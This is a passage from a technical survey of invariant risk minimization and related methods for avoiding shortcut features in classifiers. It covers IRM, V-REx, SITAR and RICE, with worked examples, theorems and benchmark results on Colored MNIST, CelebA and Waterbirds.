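The slope depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, which ordinary training needs anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues estimate its square by multiplying the slopes from two random batches of the same environment. The method therefore works with any network that gradient descent can train. As usual with gradient descent, the optimizer can stop at a poor solution, and the penalty makes this more likely because it is not convex even for linear predictors.

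IRMv1 gives up the stricter condition that EILLS places on the prediction error. The EILLS penalty is zero only if the error is uncorrelated with every variable the predictor uses. IRMv1 requires only that the error be uncorrelated with the prediction, which is one equation per environment regardless of the number of inputs.

### A false solution in the running example

For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the IRMv1 penalty is zero at a given s if

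2b²s² − 2b(1 − a)s + a² − a + b² = 0.

If b = 0, the only solutions are a = 0 (the constant guess) and a = 1 (the causal predictor), and both satisfy the equation for every s. If b is not zero, the equation is quadratic in s, so at most two values of s can satisfy it. A linear predictor that uses the shortcut can therefore satisfy the equation in at most two environments.

With s = 1 and s = 2, exactly one such predictor passes, with weights of −0.5 on X1 and 0.5 on X2. Its squared error is 1.5 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The average is 1, the same as for the causal predictor, so the two tie under IRM's objective. At s = −1, this predictor's error is 6.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor and 2 for the constant guess.

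The tie occurs for almost any two training values of s, leaving one false solution that is exactly as good in training as the causal predictor. When the penalty is zero, the error at s is 2 − a − 2bs. The two solutions of the quadratic equation add up to (1 − a)/b, so the average error over the two environments is always 2 − a − (1 − a) = 1.

If the noise is normal, the false solution also satisfies the original two-level constraint, because the average of Y among inputs with the same prediction equals that prediction in both environments. The failure therefore doesn't come from replacing the constraint with a penalty either. Adding a third environment with a different s leaves only the causal predictor and the constant guess.

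### Penalizing differences in risk

The false solution has very different errors in the two environments, and another method penalizes exactly that. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose V-REx, which minimizes

sum of the risks + β × variance of the risks across environments.

The background rule for cows and camels shows why equal risks might help. Its error rates in the three countries are 20%, 10% and 90%. No mixture of the first two countries could produce an error above 20%, but the third country's distribution is eight times the first's minus seven times the second's, so the error there is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. If the shift between training environments continues in the same direction, a small difference in risk between them becomes large, while equal risks stay equal.

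V-REx penalizes the weights (−0.5, 0.5), but with only two environments it has a false solution of its own:

| Weights on X1 and X2 | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 2 | Error at s = −1 | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | zero | zero |
| 1 and 0 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | zero | zero |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | zero | positive |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | positive | zero |

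ERM trained only at s = 1 gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). They have the lowest error of all linear predictors with equal risks in the two environments, so V-REx selects them over the causal predictor even if β is very large. The error is again quadratic in s, and a third value of s removes this solution too.

Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear models. A predictor whose risk is equal across environments has the causal weights if the environments include three interventions on each input variable, each fixing it at a different constant. With 100 inputs, that makes 300 interventions. They also assume that all the causes of Y are measured and that its noise does not vary across environments.

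The last assumption is the main way V-REx differs from IRM. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. The causal predictor then has mean squared errors of 1 and 4, so V-REx penalizes it, although IRM does not. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly in simulations of this kind.

In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, and they replace its variance penalty with the square root of the variance. With two environments, the square root is half the gap between their risks. Adding β times this penalty to the average risk gives the higher-risk environment a weight of (1 + β)/2 and the lower-risk one a weight of (1 − β)/2. At β = 1 the method minimizes the higher of the two training risks, and at β = 15 the weights are 8 and −7, as in the third country.

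### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and the digits 5–9 another, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training and test. They colored each image red or green according to its final label, with enough exceptions that color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment.

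The table gives average accuracy over the training environments and accuracy in the test environment. The results for V-REx and for the highest training risk come from Krueger and colleagues, who reused the settings chosen for IRM.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimizing the highest training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
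| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a network that never saw the colors, which was impressive for a method that wasn't told which feature was the shortcut. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by its accuracy in the training and test environments together, while they set ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings. IRM still generally had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. However, the network with the lowest training objective did notably worse on the test data than a constant guess of zero, so someone without test data would have picked a bad model.

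Krueger and colleagues also made versions in which the training environments differed in how common each class, digit or shade was. V-REx did better than IRM in all of them. In the most unbalanced versions, none of 340 random settings brought IRM above chance, and V-REx exceeded it in only 2% to 24% of its trials.

### More environments than shortcuts

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM can recover an invariant predictor from d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. For the running example, with d = 2 and r = 1, this gives the three environments we found above. Each Colored MNIST image consists of 392 numbers, so the theorem would require 783 environments even for a linear predictor with r = 1. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic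 because two environments often sufficed in their experiments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues find the exact threshold for a simple classification model. In each environment,

- the label y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities,
- the core features are normal with mean y·μ_c and a fixed variance,
- the shortcut features are normal with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment,
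- the input x is a function of all these features from which one could in principle recover them.

If each environment supplies unlimited data and x is a linear function of the features, then, apart from coincidences among the means and variances, the best predictor that uses only core features is the optimum of the IRM objective exactly when there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk. The optimum then uses shortcuts, so a better optimizer would not help.

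Two shortcuts can look invariant in combination even when neither is invariant alone. Suppose the photographs have two shortcut features, color and brightness, each with variance 1. Their means for cows are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second, with the opposite signs for camels. Each feature relates differently to the label in the two countries, but their sum has mean 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both countries. It is right 98% of the time. A classifier based on a core feature with variance 1 and mean 1 for cows and −1 for camels is right only 84% of the time. Using both the core feature and the sum raises accuracy to 99%, so IRM selects the predictor that uses both. In a country where color and brightness have means of −2 and −1 for cows, that predictor is right about 7% of the time.

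A third country where both means are 2 would expose the sum as a false feature, because the sum's mean there is 4. In general, each environment adds one equation that a false feature must satisfy, and a combination of k shortcuts has k weights that can be adjusted to satisfy them. The running example needs three environments for one shortcut, one more than this theorem requires, because it is a regression problem and does not fit the theorem's model.

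Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three core and six shortcut dimensions. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed when the shortcuts reversed, although with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, it did far better than ERM. They had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

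For real photographs, the number of shortcut dimensions is unknown and probably large. A few hospitals or countries are unlikely to outnumber them.

### A network that recognizes its training environments

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend their theorem to nonlinear networks by showing that each new environment rules out some false solutions, but they could not find a suitable condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong, because a nonlinear network can behave differently on inputs that look like the training data than on inputs that do not.

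They construct such a predictor in three steps:

1. Around the mean of the shortcut features for each label in each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain almost all the data with that label and environment.
2. If an input's shortcut features fall inside any of the balls, set them to zero and pass on only the core features.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, pass on everything, and apply the classifier that ERM would use.

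This predictor is identical to the best invariant one on almost all the training data, and the share where they can differ is tiny in high dimensions. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions of variance 1, most points lie about 32 units from their mean, and balls of radius 39 around the means miss at most about 3 in 10^14 training points. The IRMv1 penalty is on the order of the square of this share, multiplied by a factor that depends on the dimension and the means, so it is practically zero. V-REx does not help, because the risks can differ only on the same tiny share of points.

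In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the predictor does what ERM would do. If the shortcuts are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

The theorem proves that such predictors exist, but not that training finds them. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the objective to favor these predictors often, because they have a lower risk than the invariant predictor on the few points outside the balls. However, a network would have to learn the boundary of the balls from almost no examples, and gradient descent may well find a simpler predictor. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a low penalty on the training environments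 protects against failure in distant ones.

### When the penalty is zero but the relation varies

The false solutions described so far arose because there were too few environments or because the test data were far from the training data. Kamath and colleagues found a problem that remains however many environments there are. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape X1 and color X2, each of which is 1 or −1, like the label Y. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, instead of 25% as in the original Colored MNIST. Color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

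Let m be the average of X2·Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The IRMv1 penalty for a predictor aX1 + bX2 is zero if

a² + b² − 0.8a + mb(1.6a − 1) = 0.

If a = 0.625, the last term vanishes for every m, and b = 0.33 makes the rest zero. This predictor passes the IRMv1 check in every possible environment, even though it uses color and is not invariant in the sense of the original constraint. It always predicts 0.29 for images with X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, but their average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. The predictor still passes because IRMv1 only checks an average over all the images, in which the differences cancel.

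The table compares the losses, defined as half the squared error. In the test environment, color disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on color | First training loss | Second training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

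With the IRM penalty, the predictor relies more on color than it does under ERM, and raising λ increases that reliance. Adding environments helps only if color is so much less predictive in them that the false solution loses its advantage in training.

The same equations explain why the original experiment worked. Shape matched the label 75% of the time, but weights with nonzero b can satisfy the equations in two environments only if shape matches the label more than about 85% of the time. IRMv1 can therefore fail on an easier task, where the core feature is more reliable.

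The effect was milder in actual networks than in these calculations. With 10% label noise, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss, but IRM's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and color separately.

Kamath and colleagues also show that exact invariance would not always be enough. In one of their examples, two different predictors are invariant across all environments, but only one has the same loss everywhere. If the other has a lower training loss, IRM selects it, although its worst-case risk is higher.

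### What stronger assumptions can recover

Two environments can be enough to identify the invariant predictors if the possible environments form a sufficiently regular family. Kamath and colleagues assume that the inputs and labels have finitely many values, and that a few parameters determine each environment's distribution. They also assume that every probability is an analytic function of these parameters, so its values on any small range determine its values everywhere. They prove that almost any two environments then have exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole family.

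The reason is that finitely many inputs can be grouped by their features in only finitely many ways. For each grouping, the average label either stays the same across the whole family of environments or matches in two of them only by coincidence. The running example doesn't satisfy the assumption, since X1 and X2 can take any value. There are infinitely many combinations aX1 + bX2, and for almost every pair of environments, one of them is invariant across both.

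This guarantee applies to the original two-level constraint, which is hard to solve. For the penalty, Kamath and colleagues need a continuous range of training environments, and even then the false solution with weights 0.625 and 0.33 remains, because it satisfies the penalty in every environment in that range. The result also assumes that the distributions are known exactly. As with faithfulness, ruling out exact coincidences does not rule out near ones, which are indistinguishable from true invariance in finite data.

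Finite data also cause the opposite problem. The core feature's relation to the label will differ slightly between samples even if it is the same in the populations, so requiring exact invariance can rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in a version with three environments by at most 0.005 each, and only the constant guess then had zero penalty. The user therefore has to tolerate some variation, but can tolerate less as the data increase. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who bound how much data this approximate version needs for its out-of-distribution loss to come close to what unlimited data would give. The bound compares IRM with its own ideal version, so it does not help where that version is wrong.

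"Probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds give another kind of guarantee, which covers new environments. Suppose the environments, such as hospitals, are independent random draws from a larger population, and we choose among H candidate predictors fixed in advance. We call a predictor unstable if it violates a chosen tolerance in more than 10% of the population. An unstable predictor stays within that tolerance in all E training environments with probability at most 0.9^E, so the probability that any unstable candidate passes in all of them is at most H × 0.9^E. For 1,000 candidates, 94 environments bring this below 5%. Any candidate that passes in all 94 is then, with 95% confidence, approximately invariant in at least 90% of hospitals.

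This argument requires no causal graph or linear model, and it works for any penalty that we can measure accurately in each environment. But the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of H. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so by the same calculation it would need about 210 million environments. Sharper bounds would reduce that number, but we would still have to limit the candidates, because a network that can behave differently near the training environments than it does elsewhere can pass any such test. The guarantee also covers only 90% of environments, which may not include the worst one. It could leave out a country where only 10% of the cows stand on grass.

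## What can be guaranteed when a method only suppresses shortcuts?

Some methods only try to make the classifier insensitive to a suspected shortcut, without looking for causes or an invariant predictor. They can work with a single training environment, whereas IRM needs more than one to compare. Their guarantees depend on how the shortcut is identified. If we know which changes to the input don't change the label, there is a theorem about worst-case risk, but if the shortcut is guessed from correlations, the available theorem describes only the training loss.

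### Reweighting needs examples in which the shortcut misleads

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) and Just Train Twice (JTT) change how much each training example counts. Group DRO needs a group label, such as "cow on sand", for every training example. It minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. The background rule is wrong about every cow on sand, so its loss in that group is high and training moves the model away from the rule.

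JTT needs no group labels for the training data. It trains an ordinary classifier for a short time, then trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first classifier relies on the background, its mistakes are mainly cows on sand and camels on grass. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) notes that JTT is sensitive to its settings, and that choosing them requires validation data with group labels.

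Neither method helps if the training data contain no cows on sand and no camels on grass. The background rule then has zero training error however we weight the examples. Yang and colleagues tested JTT in this situation by training it to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed all blond men and all women with other hair colors from the training data, which made gender a perfect shortcut. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 28.3%, compared with 29.4% for ERM.

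### Isolating the shortcut in part of the representation

Chroma-VAE was designed for this case. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. A penalty keeps the latent variables close to independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The method has three steps:

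1. Divide the latent variables into a small part and a large part.
2. Train the VAE to reconstruct images from both parts, and at the same time train a classifier that sees only the small part.
3. Discard this classifier and train a new one on the large part.

A shortcut such as color takes little information to store and predicts the label well, so it should end up in the small part. The large part has to store whatever else the decoder needs. On Colored MNIST, where the best possible accuracy without color is 75%, the final classifier reached 72.4% on the test data and the discarded one reached 14.5%. On the CelebA task, worst-group accuracy rose to 54.4%.

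Yang and colleagues give no theorem for Chroma-VAE, and they expect it to struggle with shortcuts that take a lot of information to store, such as a whole landscape. The VAE must also model the images well. On chest X-rays from two sources with different pneumonia rates, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%.

Pal and colleagues found that most of the robustness on Colored MNIST disappears with logistic regression or a small neural network. The original result used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares distances between images. They conclude that the large part still contains the shortcut on a smaller scale. If a color variable shrinks from ±1 to ±0.01, it barely affects the distances, but a linear classifier can restore its original scale by multiplying it by 100.

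### SITAR: more noise where the correlation is stronger

Pal and colleagues leave the shortcut in the representation and train the classifier to ignore it, a method they call SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization). SITAR starts from a β-VAE, a VAE that multiplies the penalty on the latent variables by β. A larger β pushes the latent variables to be more independent. Ideally, the representation is then disentangled, with separate dimensions encoding separate properties, such as a digit's color and shape.

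For each batch of training images, SITAR does the following:

1. It encodes every image as a vector z of latent variables.
2. It gives each dimension i a score vᵢ, the absolute correlation between the label and the encoder's mean value for that dimension.
3. It creates a noisy copy of z by adding α·vᵢ·eᵢ to each dimension, where the eᵢ are independent normal variables with variance 1 and α sets the overall strength.
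4. It updates the encoder, decoder and classifier to reduce

VAE loss + cross-entropy(f(noisy z), label) + λ × ‖f(noisy z) − f(z)‖².

Here f gives the classifier's raw score for each class, and cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. The last term, the consistency loss, is low if the noise hardly changes the scores. SITAR adds no noise at test time.

The method depends on the hypothesis that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. Pal and colleagues trained a β-VAE on Colored MNIST without labels, and its highest-scoring dimension (about 0.72) controlled the digit's color and left the shape mostly unchanged. On CelebA, the highest-scoring dimension mainly changed a person's apparent gender.

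### Why the penalty is nine to one

Let Jᵢ be the slope of the class scores with respect to dimension i. If the noise is small,

f(noisy z) − f(z) ≈ Σ α·vᵢ·eᵢ·Jᵢ.

Squaring this sum produces the products eᵢeⱼ, which average 0 for different dimensions and 1 for the same dimension. The expected consistency loss is therefore about

α² Σ vᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖².

A dimension whose correlation with the label is 0.9 has vᵢ² = 0.81, while a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.09, so the penalty for the same slope is nine times as large in the first dimension as in the second.

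The cross-entropy term adds a similar penalty. Let g be the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores, H its matrix of second derivatives, and Kᵢ the second derivative of f in dimension i. Expanding to second order and averaging over the noise gives

total ≈ cross-entropy(f(z), label) + α² Σ vᵢ² [λ‖Jᵢ‖² + ½JᵢᵀHJᵢ + ½g·Kᵢ].

The first two terms in the brackets are never negative. The third is zero for a linear classifier and can have either sign for a curved one. All three are multiplied by vᵢ².

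The expansion assumes small noise, but the main Colored MNIST experiments use α = 1. This adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to the color dimension, whose own standard deviation should be about 1.

### What the penalty does to a linear predictor

For a linear predictor with squared error, we can calculate the effect exactly, even for large noise. Suppose the label and the latent variables all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the latent variables are uncorrelated with one another. If dimension i has correlation rᵢ with the label, the SITAR loss equals the ordinary squared error plus c Σ rᵢ²wᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight and c = α²(1 + λ). The best weight is

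wᵢ = rᵢ/(1 + c·rᵢ²).

The table uses a shortcut with correlation 0.9 and core dimensions with correlation 0.3. The last two columns give the covariance between prediction and label after the shortcut's correlation reverses to −0.9. A negative value means the prediction tends to be wrong.

| c | Weight on the shortcut | Weight on each core dimension | After reversal, one core dimension | After reversal, two core dimensions |
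|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.008 |

The penalty shifts weight from the shortcut to the core feature but never removes the shortcut. With one core dimension, the covariance stays negative at every noise level, because rᵢ²/(1 + c·rᵢ²) is always larger for the stronger correlation. With two core dimensions, the covariance becomes positive once c exceeds about 8.6. In this simplified version, SITAR can overcome a reversed shortcut only if the core information is spread over several dimensions, as the shape of a digit probably is.

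### Results without any misleading examples

Pal and colleagues varied the share of Colored MNIST training images in which color matches the label. One baseline, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased classifier performs poorly on. The table shows accuracy on test data where the link between color and label is reversed.

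| Method | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| JTT | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.5% | 64.3% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

SITAR's most impressive result is in the last column, where color predicts every training label and SITAR still gets within five points of the best possible accuracy without color. It used the same settings throughout. Its drawback is that it does about four points worse than ERM in the first column, where color carries no information.

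The results on photographs are weaker. The next table gives worst-group accuracy when the training data contain no misleading examples. The second CelebA task is to predict whether someone is labeled attractive, with smiling as the shortcut. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water.

| Method | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, attractive | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
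| ERM | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| JTT | 26.3% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 25.3% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

SITAR has the highest accuracy on all three tasks. But each task has two classes, so random guessing would score about 50% in every group. By this standard, SITAR is moderately useful on CelebA and worse than guessing on Waterbirds.

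SITAR is much more accurate when it uses a pretrained image network and the standard training data, which include some misleading examples. Its worst-group accuracy is then 81.1% on CelebA and 87.3% on Waterbirds, about the same as JTT's (81.1% and 86.7%) and well above ERM's (47.2% and 72.6%). Pal and colleagues selected models for these runs by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which again requires group labels.

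SITAR was also tested on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals used for tumor detection. After training on three hospitals, SITAR was 83.3% accurate on the other two, compared with 81.6% for ERM. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than SITAR's standard deviation across runs (2.1 points).

Further experiments on Colored MNIST show that SITAR needs all its parts. Test accuracy is about 10%, the same as for ERM, if there is no noise or if β is too small to separate color from shape. Adding equal noise to every dimension does not help either.

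Without the consistency loss, SITAR also does no better than ERM. This is surprising because, in the expansion, the cross-entropy penalizes the shortcut even by itself. One possible reason is that this part of the penalty fades as the classifier becomes confident. With two classes, H is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

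### When the assumptions fail

The theorem shows which slopes SITAR discourages during training, but it doesn't limit the test error. Such a limit would follow if the slopes were small everywhere. Suppose the difference between two class scores never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of the shortcut dimension. A shift in the shortcut from 2 to −2 can then change this difference by at most 0.4, so every image with a larger difference keeps its predicted class. But SITAR only controls an average of the slopes near the training images. If no training image shows a cow on sand, the slope could be steep near such images. A new background might also change several latent variables, including those meant to represent the animal's shape.

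The hypothesis about correlations can also be false. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's synthetic data, a core feature indicates the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85%. When the shortcut's signal was made 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. A standard image network showed the same bias when the shortcut was the color of a large circle and the core feature the color of a small square.

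In the generated data, the core feature's correlation with the label is 0.79 and the shortcut's is 0.72. If each had its own latent dimension, SITAR would penalize the core feature 1.2 times as heavily as the shortcut. The damage is greater when the gap between the correlations is wider. Swapping the two correlations in the linear example gives the core feature a weight of 0.10 and the shortcut a weight of 0.16 at c = 10. Without noise, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.3.

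Pal and colleagues answer part of this concern with the case where color carries no information. They argue that the scores are then fairly even, so the penalty is mild, and that the consistency loss does not erase the dimensions it affects. The small loss of accuracy supports this. SITAR also works in the 70% column, even though shape is the better predictor there, matching the label 75% of the time. This is probably because no single dimension contains all the information about shape. Neither case tests a strong core feature that occupies one dimension and competes with a weaker shortcut.

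If disentanglement fails, the penalty can stop falling more heavily on shortcuts than on core features. As we saw with rotations, independent normal latent variables can be mixed and remain independent. Suppose the core variable has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and the shortcut has 0.9, but the encoder learns their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These have correlations of about 0.85 and 0.42 with the label. A classifier that uses only the shortcut now depends equally on both dimensions, so its penalty is (0.72 + 0.18)/2 = 0.45 times α². A classifier that uses only the core feature has the same penalty. With the original variables, the penalty was 0.81 times α² for the shortcut classifier and 0.09 times α² for the core classifier.

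Pal and colleagues propose choosing a β of at least 1, and accuracy on Colored MNIST does rise sharply there. But Yang and colleagues found that raising β above 1 reduced Chroma-VAE's test accuracy, to 62.8% at β = 10 and 49.4% at β = 100. They suggest that pressure for independence cannot separate color and shape because both correlate with the label, and so with each other. SITAR could face the same problem, since it also trains its encoder together with a classifier.

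Pal and colleagues attribute the 31.0% result on Waterbirds to poor disentanglement, and cite the 87.3% result with a pretrained network as confirmation. The comparison cannot establish the cause, because the training data also differed, with misleading examples included for the higher result.

### How much data and computation removal can take

A change in a feature's correlation with the label between environments is better evidence of a shortcut than the size of the correlation. In the running example, suppose s is 1/2 in one environment and 1/4 in the other. The shortcut X2 then has a correlation with Y of 0.58 in the first and 0.33 in the second, while the cause X1 has a correlation of 0.71 in both. SITAR's score would rate X1 as the likelier shortcut, even though only X2's correlation changes.

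In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study what is needed to exploit such differences. Their inputs have d dimensions, of which k contain the core information and the rest contain shortcuts. Their measure of diversity, γ, is roughly how much a shortcut feature's average value varies between environments when the core features stay the same.

In their linear model, if the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core dimensions. Otherwise the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

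k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where E is the number of environments. Doubling γ therefore saves as much data as quadrupling E. The result requires environments that vary every combination of shortcuts, which takes at least d − k + 1 of them, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM.

Finding the core feature can be intractable even with enough data. Zhou and colleagues start from a problem in which Y depends on many variables only through a hidden weighted sum of a few of them. They assume that exhaustive search can find this sum from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can. They then copy the problem into every environment and add one column, W = μY + noise, where μ differs between environments. W is a shortcut of the same kind as X2 in the running example, and the hidden sum is the core feature. A fast algorithm for finding the core feature would also solve the original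 problem, so none can exist if the assumption is true. Two environments are enough for this argument.

The weak point of Zhou and colleagues' result is its hardness assumption, which they do not derive from any of the similar problems believed to be hard. They also point out that a simple version of the problem is easy. If each variable's covariance with Y reveals its weight in the sum, estimating the covariances solves the problem. The NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues needs only the standard assumption that P and NP differ.

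The construction also shows why suppressing a shortcut may not be enough. W is easy to detect because its covariance with Y changes between environments, but it is hard to find something else that predicts Y once W is removed.

Zhou and colleagues list four conditions under which recovery becomes easier:

- The core part involves only a few variables, so a search through small subsets finds it. The hidden sum also involves few of the variables, but their number grows with the size of the problem.
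- A matrix that is quick to compute from differences between environments clearly separates core directions from shortcut directions.
- Each shortcut's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, while those of the core features stay stable.
- Core and shortcut features are uncorrelated within every environment, so we can test one variable at a time.

They think that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet the third condition, because their shortcuts are simple and change strongly.

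The simulations mostly used four environments and 20 variables, four of them core. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. The table shows how changing one factor at a time affected the share of core variables that a method correctly selected.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
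| Core variables from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Choosing four of 20 variables at random would also get 20% right on average, so the method learned essentially nothing at the lowest diversity.

More data helped on images as well. In a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, IRM was 72% accurate on the test data, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on gray images. With 2,000 training images, IRM was 91% accurate, compared with 93% for the classifier trained on gray images.

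The image experiments on diversity are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, moving from the "low diversity" to the "high diversity" setting raised worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86% for IRM and from 79% to 87% for Group DRO. But ERM, which ignores environments, gained the most, from 68% to 84%. The background predicts the bird less strongly in the high-diversity setting, so the shortcut is weaker to begin with. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this difference between the settings is only a stand-in for γ.

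### A guarantee from known transformations

A stronger guarantee is possible if we know some changes to the input that cannot affect the label. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, assume that

Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the core feature, such as the outline of a cow, and η is noise that is independent of g(X) and has the same distribution everywhere. The functions m and g are fixed but unknown. Everything else about X can vary between environments, including how the background relates to the animal.

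A causal invariant transformation T changes an input x but leaves its core feature g(x) unchanged, so g(T(x)) = g(x). For example, we may be unable to specify which pixels form a cow's outline, but we know that replacing the background does not alter the outline. A set of such transformations is a causal essential set if, for any two inputs with the same core feature, some finite sequence of transformations from the set turns one into the other.

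Wang and colleagues prove that one environment is then enough. Among all predictors whose output stays the same under every transformation in the set, the one with the lowest ordinary risk in that environment also has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments that fit the model.

The proof first shows that the predictor is a function of g(X) alone, because transformations link any two inputs with the same core feature and the predictor must give linked inputs the same output. It then shows that the best such function in one environment is the best in all of them, because the relation between g(X) and Y is the same in every environment. Predictors that use more of the input cannot have a lower worst-case risk, because for every environment there is another with the same core features in which the rest of the input gives no further information about Y.

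In the running example, suppose we have data only from s = 1 but know that changing X2 by any amount leaves the cause of Y unchanged. The output of a linear predictor aX1 + bX2 stays the same under these changes only if b = 0. Ordinary regression on X1 then gives the causal weight of 1, which IRM needed three environments to find.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right transformations. If we only know that adding exactly 1 to X2 is harmless, a nonlinear predictor can still use the digits after the decimal point. Rotating a photograph of a cow leaves the grass in the picture, so a classifier that is invariant to rotation can still rely on the background. A wrong transformation removes information the predictor needs. Wang and colleagues give rotation as a harmless change to a handwritten digit, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a classifier that ignores this rotation can't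 tell the two apart.

Their training method, RICE, replaces exact invariance with a penalty:

average loss + λ₀ × average over images of the largest difference between h(x) and h(T(x)),

where h is the predictor and the largest difference is over the available transformations. This closely resembles SITAR's consistency loss, but the changes to the input come from prior knowledge or a separate model instead of correlations with the label.

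In one experiment, each digit class had its own colors in training, and the test images had random colors. The transformation replaced each colored image with its black-and-white original. RICE reached 96.9% test accuracy, compared with 13.3% for ERM and 15.8% for IRM. All the methods trained on both the colored images and the originals, but only RICE used the match between each colored image and its original.

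On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to translate images between the training styles. RICE averaged 88.4% accuracy on styles left out of training, and ERM averaged 85.5%. Adding the translated images to ERM's training data raised its average to 85.7%, so most of RICE's gain came from the penalty. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the translations were learned from data, some of them distorted the image, and they converted images only between styles seen in training.

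## Does the right invariance depend on whether the features cause the label?

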